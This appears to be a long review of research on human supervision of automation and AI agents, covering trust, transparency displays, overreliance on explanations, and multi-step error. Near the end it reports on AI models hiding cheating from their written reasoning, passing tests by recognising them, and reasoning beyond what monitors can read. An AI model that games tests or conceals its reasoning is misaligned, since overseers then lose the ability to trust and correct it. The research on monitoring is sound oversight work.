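Guessing would give 50% on the first question, so students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own program. The generation effect probably explains part of this, because they had not written the code. But it can't easily explain the result in the third row, where the students could see the code and only had to say what it did.

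The last row is an exception, because students with the agent were about as good as the others at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a website behaves without learning its code. If the second explanation is right, a user who delegates may know enough to use the product but not to check or repair it.

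Students who had used the agent also reported understanding their code less. Across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their test scores, so the ratings were a rough guide to what they knew. The students still preferred the agent, despite the lower understanding reported with it. The practitioners' 73% is not directly comparable, because they rated their understanding of the agent's behaviour, while the students rated their understanding of a small program they had just finished.

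Approving the agent's changes did not make up for having the agent write them. Students who accepted its edits one file at a time scored 78%, while those who just gave the next instruction scored 62%. Each group had only six or seven students, and the first group already knew more about programming. Even so, the first group scored lower than the average student with the chatbot.

A simpler test in the chat experiment was whether people noticed that the agent had revealed something sensitive. Among those whose agent had access to their secrets, 68% noticed if it asked at risky moments, 62% if they approved every message and 58% if it never asked. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that handing back control at the right moment helps people oversee an agent. But each group had only 50 people, so the difference between the first two is three people. Slightly more people removed a secret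 when they approved every message (30) than when the agent asked only at risky moments (28).

More than a third of these participants did not notice the leak at all, although they had written down the secrets a few minutes earlier. Salerno and colleagues describe a related result by Yan, who had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. These people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

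### Why there is no single curve

The successful version of the agent in the chat experiment differed from the others in when it asked its users, so the experiment doesn't show that trust is generally highest at a medium level of autonomy. An agent that asked about every third message at random would also have medium autonomy, but its users would have no reason to think that it protected their secrets. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the successful version's user would be an approver, but that label doesn't specify whether the agent asks at the right moments.

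This also fits the student study, where trust changed although the agent's autonomy did not. Trust is likely to stay fairly level while an agent does things that its user can check or undo. It is likely to drop when the agent takes an irreversible step without asking, and to recover if the agent reliably stops before such steps. Understanding seems to depend more on how much of the work people still do themselves. An approval step adds little to their understanding unless they have to think about what they are approving.

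Someone who uses an agent for a year without seeing a mistake may trust it more each month while knowing less about the work it does, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal this loss of understanding. None of these experiments lasted more than about two hours, but 33.6% of the practitioners who answered the questions about permissions had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

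## Does showing the machine's reasoning help the people who supervise it?

Showing supervisors how a system reached its advice usually helps them accept good advice, and often makes them faster, but it does less to help them catch bad advice. There is little evidence that showing the reasoning makes up for what people lose when a machine runs a whole process by itself.

The hope is that a better display will help supervisors when the machine fails and have no drawback while it works, which Wickens calls a "free lunch". The display should do this if supervisors handle failures badly because they can't see what the machine is doing. But if the cause is that they no longer do the work themselves, the remedy is to automate less, which gives up some of the benefit of automation.

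### What the machine intends, why, and what it expects

Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used a model of transparency that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It has three levels, which roughly match the three parts of situation awareness:

- Level 1 covers what the machine is doing or proposes to do, and its goal.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind this.
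- Level 3 adds what the machine expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

One display in the review was for an autonomous machine that follows a squad of soldiers. Level 1 showed the machine's current resources, level 2 showed its priorities, and level 3 showed how its plan would affect its resources later.

In the loan example, level 1 would be the recommendation to refuse. Level 2 would be the recorded income and the rule it failed to meet, and level 3 would be the estimated chance of default, with a margin of error. An employee could spot the missing payslip at level 2 if the display also listed the documents behind the income figure. Level 3 would add only a precise estimate based on the wrong income.

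A higher level therefore means more kinds of information, which may or may not be useful. In one experiment, a robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that it turned to avoid a collision did not improve people's situation awareness, perhaps because they could have guessed the reason.

### A side view for air traffic controllers

Wickens's evidence for a free lunch comes from experiments by Trapsilawati and colleagues on conflicts between aircraft. A controller's radar shows traffic from above, which makes it hard to judge whether one aircraft will climb into another. In the experiments, software suggested how to resolve each conflict, for example by telling one aircraft to climb, and the controller could accept or reject the advice. All 48 participants had air traffic control experience. Half had a second display that showed the aircraft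 and the recommended manoeuvre from the side.

The software was right for several blocks of trials, then gave advice that would have sent an aircraft too close to a third aircraft. The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from this first failure. Participants who had the side view also gave better answers to questions about the traffic, such as the relative altitude of a flight.

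The side view showed the data the software was working from, but not its reasoning. Wickens also counts this as transparency. A controller who can see the third aircraft can reject the advice without knowing how the software produced it. As with the missing payslip, a stated reason would not reveal something the software had overlooked.

Each person can have only one first failure, so the comparison includes at most 24 responses in each group. A side view might also help anyone who directs air traffic, with or without automation. To show that it reduces a problem that automation causes, researchers would have to test both displays at a low and a high degree of automation, when the software works and when it fails. If the side view does reduce the problem, the gap in performance between the two degrees after a failure should be smaller with it. Wickens said in 2021 that this experiment "remains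 to be done".

### Pilots who did better with less on the screen

A later experiment comes closer because it varied both the display and how independently the automation acted. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks. When the estimated workload got too high, the automation either took over a task or suggested doing so and let the pilot decide. The display either showed or omitted the automation's state and rationale.

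The fuller display raised pilots' workload and made them worse at monitoring and multitasking, although Vogl and colleagues had expected it to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. Pilots understood the situation better, and could better predict what came next, with the sparser display. Letting them decide when to hand over a task had a stronger effect on their understanding than the display did, with an effect size of 0.58 against 0.29.

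Of the four combinations, a transparent display with automation that took over without asking produced the worst results. Transparency should have helped most there if it made up for the drawbacks of independent automation. The best results came from a sparse display with automation that waited for the pilot's consent.

The experiment did not compare how pilots coped with failures, so it isn't the test that Wickens asked for. It also used simple tasks on a basic simulator, where an extra panel was one more thing to watch. An explanation of why the automation took over the fuel tanks may not have been worth the time it took to read.

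### Single components and whole procedures in a nuclear plant

Display design may explain some of these differences. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator.

In two of the experiments, operators ran the plant while automation controlled local parts of it. This automation included controllers, automatic programs and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The more transparent displays marked automatic activity beside the component it affected. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex.

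Situation awareness improved in only one of these two experiments, where spoken and visual messages told operators what equipment had failed and why. Messages that left out the reason did not improve awareness, which suggests that reasons matter. But the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than actual awareness. The faster responses are better evidence that the displays helped.

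In the remaining experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for starting a cold plant, while the operators watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. In one version, they had to work out its progress from the plant's readings. The other version added two displays showing the automation's current step, alerts, upcoming actions and past activity. These displays did not improve the operators' situation awareness, their workload or how well they achieved their goals. Operators who had the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less often.

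The displays changed along with the level of automation, so the results don't show that transparency stops working once automation runs the whole procedure. The helpful information appeared next to the components, while the unhelpful information was on separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. Testing this would require putting the same information about the procedures into the operators' main displays.

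Skraaning and Jamieson think transparency can offset the effects of hidden automation in single components, but they warn designers against assuming that it also works for "agent-oriented" automation. An AI agent with a separate activity log is more like the automated start-up than like a single valve controller.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In many experiments, software gives advice and the supervisor makes the final decision. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Some scores counted more than others, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change the scores. The software recommended a vehicle, but sometimes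 ignored a hazard or got its effect wrong.

All participants could see the software's final scores, and half could also see which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the map showed that a storm would add 14 minutes but the software had added only 10, people with the fuller display could compare the two numbers directly, while the others had to redo the sum to find the mistake.

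People with the fuller display took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. They also more often accepted correct advice while correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate (94% compared with 88%). People who saw less detail did worse on this measure when the software was less reliable, but those with the fuller display did not.

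The display did not change how much people trusted the software. They trusted software that was right 90% of the time more than software that was right 65% of the time, whichever display they had. This is reasonable, since the extra detail was there to help them judge each piece of advice and did not make the software more reliable.

But the fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. With the more reliable software, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% without it. People who had the fuller display and the less reliable software rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the details less closely when the software was usually right.

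In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found much the same pattern with 131 students and software that was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with a brief display, which showed only how much each score counted, and 100 with a full display. About half also saw a label giving the software's confidence in each recommendation.

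| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, no confidence label | 85% | 72% | 11.9 | 2.29 |
| Full, no confidence label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 2.58 |
| Brief, with label | 87% | 72% | 11.4 | 2.52 |
| Full, with label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 2.62 |

By these figures, students without the label chose correctly about 82% of the time with the brief display and 86% or 87% with the full one. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. In 20 practice missions without the software, the same students were right 84% of the time and took 14.0 seconds. The comparison is rough because the practice was short and came first, but it suggests that the software with the brief display saved them time without improving their choices.

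Tatasciore and colleagues also separated two reasons why people might accept more correct advice. They might be better at telling good advice from bad, or just more willing to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Signal detection theory then defines

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two kinds of advice apart, and a more negative c means they lean more towards agreeing.

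Across all the students, the full display raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15 and moved bias from −0.25 to −0.39. Both changes came almost entirely from a rise in H, since F stayed at about 27 or 28%. The stronger bias therefore means that the students agreed more often, and nearly all of the extra agreement was with correct advice.

It is less clear why they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice when the full display contained what they needed to catch it. People may check advice less closely once they have seen a clear explanation of it. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots checked proposed landing sites less when the display was more transparent.

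Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to solve this. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate got a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their decisions more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

Some people may also be unable to use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared three levels of transparency in the same kind of vehicle task. More transparency improved accuracy only for people with a higher capacity to control their attention. An average over all participants can hide this difference. The difference also matters in control rooms, where supervisors often have to attend to several things at once.

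*Deciphering automation transparency* points out another problem with this research. Earlier experiments combined the extra information with a recommendation, and the recommendation itself may encourage people to agree. If so, supervisors might use the information better if they had to decide for themselves.

Other tasks have shown no benefit. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) had 24 chemical engineering students judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. The software's explanations showed which measurements had mattered most, the rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved performance, reliance, trust or workload. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

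### Does it help to know how confident the software is?

A confidence label could help supervisors decide when to check more carefully. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the software labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and students knew that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, with 45 of every 50 highly confident recommendations right, and 30 of every 50 somewhat confident ones.

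Students did use the labels. They rejected 74% of the software's wrong advice when it was less confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its correct advice when it was less confident (87%, compared with 91%). The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the software, but did not make them significantly better at telling which recommendations were wrong. Students with labels did no better overall than students without them, as the table shows.

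A supervisor who sees a 60% confidence label knows that four in ten such recommendations are wrong, but not whether this one is. A hazard missing from the calculation is evidence about this particular recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to check the detailed display at the right moments, but the two kinds of information did not reinforce each other in this way.

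Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence scores. In their task, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from a collision with the help of software that recommended a turn. Half of them saw a confidence score with each recommendation. Students followed the recommendations about equally often with the score (75%) and without it (72%), and their trust and the safety of their manoeuvres did not differ significantly either.

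These scores varied less than the software's actual reliability. The software showed 65 to 69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41% of the time, and 75 to 80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. The students also got feedback after every trial, so they could learn when the software was likely to be wrong. Across both groups, they followed it 81% of the time on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about scores that track reliability more closely, or about work in which people rarely find out whether the software was right.

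Pharmer and colleagues had more success explaining the software's rules before the task, though this evidence is weak. Ships normally turn right to pass behind each other, and students tended to reject advice to turn left. In another experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the software took this rule into account. They followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study.

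But the software had also changed, since the earlier version ignored the rule, and every group in the new experiment received the explanation. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement. If the benefit is real, it may come from answering a specific doubt. A student who knows the software has considered the rule has less reason to think a left turn is a mistake.

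### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have tried to settle the question by combining many experiments, and have reached different conclusions.

| Synthesis | Experiments | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Grouped results by what the person had to do | Promising for people who judge proposals or supervise, unclear for people who only watch |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Combined effect sizes | Better accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and more dependence on automation |
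| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, 10 in one pooled analysis | Combined effect sizes from closely comparable experiments | Cannot conclude that performance improves on average |

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is the most favourable of these. The size of the benefit is hard to tell because Pharmer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the meta-analysis, describe its effect on accuracy as large in their introduction and as small to medium in their discussion.

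The syntheses disagree partly because they differ in which displays they group together as one treatment. "Transparency" can mean a side view of air traffic, a confidence score or a list of procedure steps. Rajabiyazdi pooled experiments only if their displays differed in a comparable way, for instance by adding one type of information, which left few experiments in each analysis. Pooling a wider range of experiments gives more statistical power, but the average may not describe any particular display.

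Whether a display seems to help also depends on which outcome is measured. Most of the software in these experiments was right most of the time, so a display that leads people to agree with it more will usually improve their average performance. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency made people depend more on automation. In the vehicle experiments, an analyst would find a benefit by counting all correct decisions, but almost none by counting only the mistakes that people caught.

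The reviews also handle variation between experiments differently. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each result went up, down or stayed the same, because uneven reporting ruled out a fuller statistical comparison. This tally can show a general trend, but it gives small experiments as much weight as large ones and doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, which is different from showing that it has no effect. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from one experiment to the next. The model weights each experiment by 1/(v + τ²), where v is the experiment's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. If the effects vary widely, the average stays uncertain even when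 each experiment is precise.

Even if showing the machine's reasoning had a clear average benefit, a designer could not be sure that it would help in a new system. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten experiments gave an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.17, and that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5. The average would be reliably above zero, but the prediction interval, which is the range for the true effect in the next system, would run from about −0.8 to 1.6. The new display could therefore plausibly do real harm. The nuclear and Army experiments show that some displays do make people perform worse.

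The experiments themselves still have weaknesses. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, which would make transparency look better than it is if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Only four of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used subject experts, and in two of those four the experts were ordinary car drivers.

The evidence is thinnest for monitoring, the role that highly automated systems leave to their supervisors. In six of the 17 experiments, people only watched the automation. Just one of those six measured their performance, and it found no benefit from the fuller display.

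## Can an explanation mislead people or leave them less certain?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, or people may not read it at all. It can also be wrong about how the system reached its answer, and readers are unlikely to notice this. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. For example, people may be more likely to read a shorter explanation, but shortening it won't help if its content is untrue.

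### Is it worth checking?

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Most early experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some found that they increased it. One common view was that people tend to favour whatever the machine suggests and an explanation only adds to their trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, often unconsciously.

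On this account, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier explanations did not make checking much easier. In one experiment where people answered questions about a passage, for example, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

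A simplified version of the account, which is not the researchers' own formula, is that people check when

p × L > C

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile for a user if the likelihood they assign to a mistake, multiplied by the trouble it would cause them, exceeds the effort of the easiest check. Suppose a bank employee thinks one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and a mistake would cause the employee 40 minutes of trouble. A check is then worth up to two minutes. If opening the documents takes five minutes, the employee will confirm the recommendation without checking. If the explanation lists the payslips beside the recorded income, the check takes 20 seconds and is worth doing. However, the 40 minutes covers only the employee's own loss, and the applicant's may be far larger.

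Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where doing the task alone took more effort. They also reduced it more when they were easier to understand. Overreliance fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

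A route through a maze is unusually easy to check because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. The account also does not easily explain the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where the fuller display made checking easier but did not help people reject wrong advice. It can explain this result if people saw little need to check, but it can fit almost any result if researchers estimate the effort and benefits of checking only afterwards. The maze studies are more convincing because the researchers deliberately varied the effort and rewards.

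### Explanations that lower people's guard

An explanation can also change how likely and how serious a mistake seems. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers measured how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

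Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced the number of correct answers that people gave up. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both changes were associated with giving up more correct answers.

Effects like these can cancel each other out, because the total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the effects through trust and responsibility. If, for example, the direct effect were −0.20 and the effects through trust and responsibility were +0.12 and +0.10, the total would be only +0.02. A researcher who measured only the total would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

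In the inequality, an explanation may lower C, the effort of checking, but also lower p and L as people perceive them. People may then skip a check even though it has become easier. This adds to the cost-benefit account without refuting it, since Vasconcelos and colleagues say they did not explore the role of trust.

The type of task matters too. A list of the features that influenced an estimate doesn't show whether the estimate is right, so people couldn't check it the way they could check a route through a maze by tracing it. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was correct, whereas the fuller display in the vehicle experiments mainly helped people accept good advice.

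Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw an explanation but only measured trust and responsibility, so they can't establish that either caused the mistakes. Their participants also made many similar decisions with little at stake in each. A loan officer who has to sign every refusal may be less inclined to hold the software responsible.

### Explanations that nobody reads

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. The participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw a table of grades, debts and family background, made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some got no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had counted towards the AI's suggestion,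 shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

To find out who was taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had passed an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

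They were not necessarily careless, because the hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. People who decided quickly did no worse than the others. Overall, participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so copying it every time would have worked about as well.

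People took roughly half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This fits the cost-benefit account, because agreement makes a mistake less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. If the people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed. Shared mistakes are even more likely when both rely on the same incomplete file. A bank employee who sees the low recorded income will agree with the software's refusal, so they have no reason to look for a missing payslip.

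When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They spent the most time on text explanations and bar charts, which were also the most persuasive. A text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, with a plausible range of 2 to 22.

More reading did not always mean better judgement. The table shows how often people who got a text switched to the AI's answer.

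| Participants who got a text | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Earlier experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The text persuaded newcomers almost equally well whether the AI was right or wrong. But these subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues looked for patterns only after collecting the data. They also tested the texts and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, so the suggestions may explain part of the difference.

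### Do probabilities, recall rates and reasons each help?

If people skim the reasons, a single number might be easier to use. *Why not both?* (2025) compared four displays, each adding something to the one before. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, to judge whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They answered alone first, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answers.

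One group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the probability the model gave it. The third also saw the model's recall rates (the share of high earners, and of everyone else, that it identified correctly). The fourth also saw charts of how much each fact influenced this prediction and the model's predictions in general. The abstract reports 120 participants and the methods section reports 112, so each group had only about 30 people.

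| Layer added | Final accuracy | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Significantly above the model's own 75%, unlike with the prediction alone | People said they relied on the model about 19% more when it was confident |
| Recall rates | Above 75%, with no clear further gain | Stated reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence |
| Feature importance | Above 75%, with no clear further gain | People understood the model better |

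The probability seems to have helped, but the evidence is modest. People who saw only the prediction also improved on their first answers. If one group passes the 75% mark and another does not, that is weaker evidence than a direct difference between them.

The evidence for the recall rates is the weakest. The charts did help people identify which facts mattered to the model, work out what would change its prediction and guess its answers. But only the people shown charts had to pass a short test on reading them before taking part, which may have made the charts look more helpful than they were. When both the participant and the model were confident, accuracy was slightly lower with the charts, which the researchers think may be a sign of overreliance.

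People also felt they understood the model better when it was more confident. Confident predictions may be easier to make sense of. But a probability of 90% contains no information about how the model works, so people can feel they understand it better without knowing any more about it.

### Why a model's account of itself can be wrong

The charts in these experiments came from a separate calculation that approximates how a model behaves, and Matschak and colleagues warn that such approximations can mislead. A language model usually writes its explanation itself, and that text can differ from the model's computation in other ways.

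A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing words again, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes for its model Claude. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text can help produce the answer, because the model computes each new word from the words before it. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, so everything in the written reasoning can be accurate while what mattered most is left out.

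An explanation that the user asks for afterwards is weaker evidence. The model writes it in reply to a new question, and nothing forces it to match the computation behind the earlier answer. Suppose an agent recommends a lender because it came first on a comparison page. When the user asks why, the agent answers that this lender has the lowest interest rate, which is true. The user checks the rate, finds it correct and lets the agent choose again next time, when the first lender on the page may be the most expensive.

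Training can widen the gap between a model's reasoning and its written account of that reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. For example, developers may accidentally let the written reasoning affect the model's grade during training, which can reward reasoning that looks good rather than complete. Even if they grade only the answer, the same model writes both the answer and the reasoning, so training on the answer can change the written reasoning too.

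Google measured an effect of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The share of the model's cheating that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the change. The reasoning may omit what a user most needs to know, such as that a program passes its tests only because the agent wrote it to recognise them.

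Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could increase models' control over their written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that reading a model's reasoning will become a less reliable way to find out what it is doing.

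Lindsey (2026) reports in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A user who reads a short, tidy explanation from such a model can't tell whether the problem was simple or the model left out most of its reasoning.

Users often don't see a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed AI companies' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI provided only summaries. Anthropic could provide the full text or a summary, but some of its models left out the reasoning by default. A summary can lose details, and the reasoning it summarizes may already have been incomplete.

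Written reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. But users learn much more when the reasoning mentions a problem than when it mentions none. For example, if an agent writes that it couldn't open a source and guessed the figure, the user has good reason to check that figure.

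### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to translate a model's activations into words without asking the model to explain itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two modified copies of a model. The first turns a list of activations, h, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone, producing an estimate, ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original list and the estimate, ‖h − ĥ‖².

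The description therefore has to contain information about the activations, or the second copy could not reconstruct them. The researchers score the result as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions can reveal things a user would never see. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

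The researchers also tested whether a description matched something that affected the model's output. When Claude was completing a rhyme, the description suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the change back into activations and added these to the model. Claude's rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

But the descriptions can contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. The training does not directly reward true statements, so a description with a high score contains useful information but may still include false claims. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. For now, the tools are better suited to developers,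 who can test a surprising description in other ways, than to users who want to know why they got a particular answer.

### Useful uncertainty and confusion

Knowing that explanations can fail may make people less certain, but this does not always help them. Uncertainty is useful when a person knows what is in doubt and how to check it. Someone who knows neither is confused and can only accept the output, reject it or guess.

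For the refused loan, a useful explanation might be "Income taken from one payslip; the second file was not read", because the employee then knows which file to open. "Refuse, 61% confidence" also creates doubt but, like the confidence labels in the vehicle experiments, doesn't show what to check.

More information can add to people's confusion, especially if it answers a different question from theirs. Recall rates are an example. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 earn more than $100,000, and the model picks out 16 of them along with 24 people who earn less. Its recall for high earners is 80%, but only 40% of its picks are right. Somebody judging a prediction of high income needs the second figure, called precision. The example in *Why not both?* of how recall could help users actually describes precision. Participants may have confused the two as well, which could be why the recall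 rates helped so little, but the researchers did not test this.

Doubt is useful when people direct it mainly at wrong outputs. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI switched to wrong advice less often than newcomers (32% against 40%), but also switched to right advice slightly less often (47% against 51%). Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think harder before accepting an AI's answer, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. They accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

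The check also has to be one the user can do. A user who can't read code gains little from learning that an agent is 70% sure its program works. If the agent warns that the program may mishandle leap years, the same user can enter 29 February and see what happens.

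## What has to be explained when a system takes many steps?

When a system takes many steps, its users need to know what it did at each step, what it assumed, and whether its parts actually checked one another. An explanation of the final output covers little of this. In the loan example, a faithful explanation of the score did not reveal the missing payslip, because that mistake happened at an earlier step. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones.

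### Twelve steps at 98%

Suppose a pipeline has 12 steps, each right 98% of the time, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 12 come out right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

If a system takes 12 steps and each is right 98% of the time, more than one run in five contains a mistake, although each step looks reliable. If a check after every step catches half of the mistakes and the system corrects them, each step is right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole run is correct then rises to 0.99¹², or about 89%.

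Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. If each step is right with probability p, and the system never corrects a mistake, the number of steps is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, the task length H is about 34 steps when the system gets 98% of steps right and 69 when it gets 99% right, so halving the mistakes roughly doubles the length of the task. By the formula, an even chance of completing a million steps requires no more than about one mistake per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how to keep mistakes from accumulating over a task of that length by splitting it into the smallest possible parts and making each part more reliable, but many tasks don't divide so neatly.

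Mistakes are also rarely independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50%, and if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ,

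P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If mistakes tend to occur together, the correlation ρ is positive and the run succeeds more often than you would expect from multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation in both models they tested on simulated household tasks.

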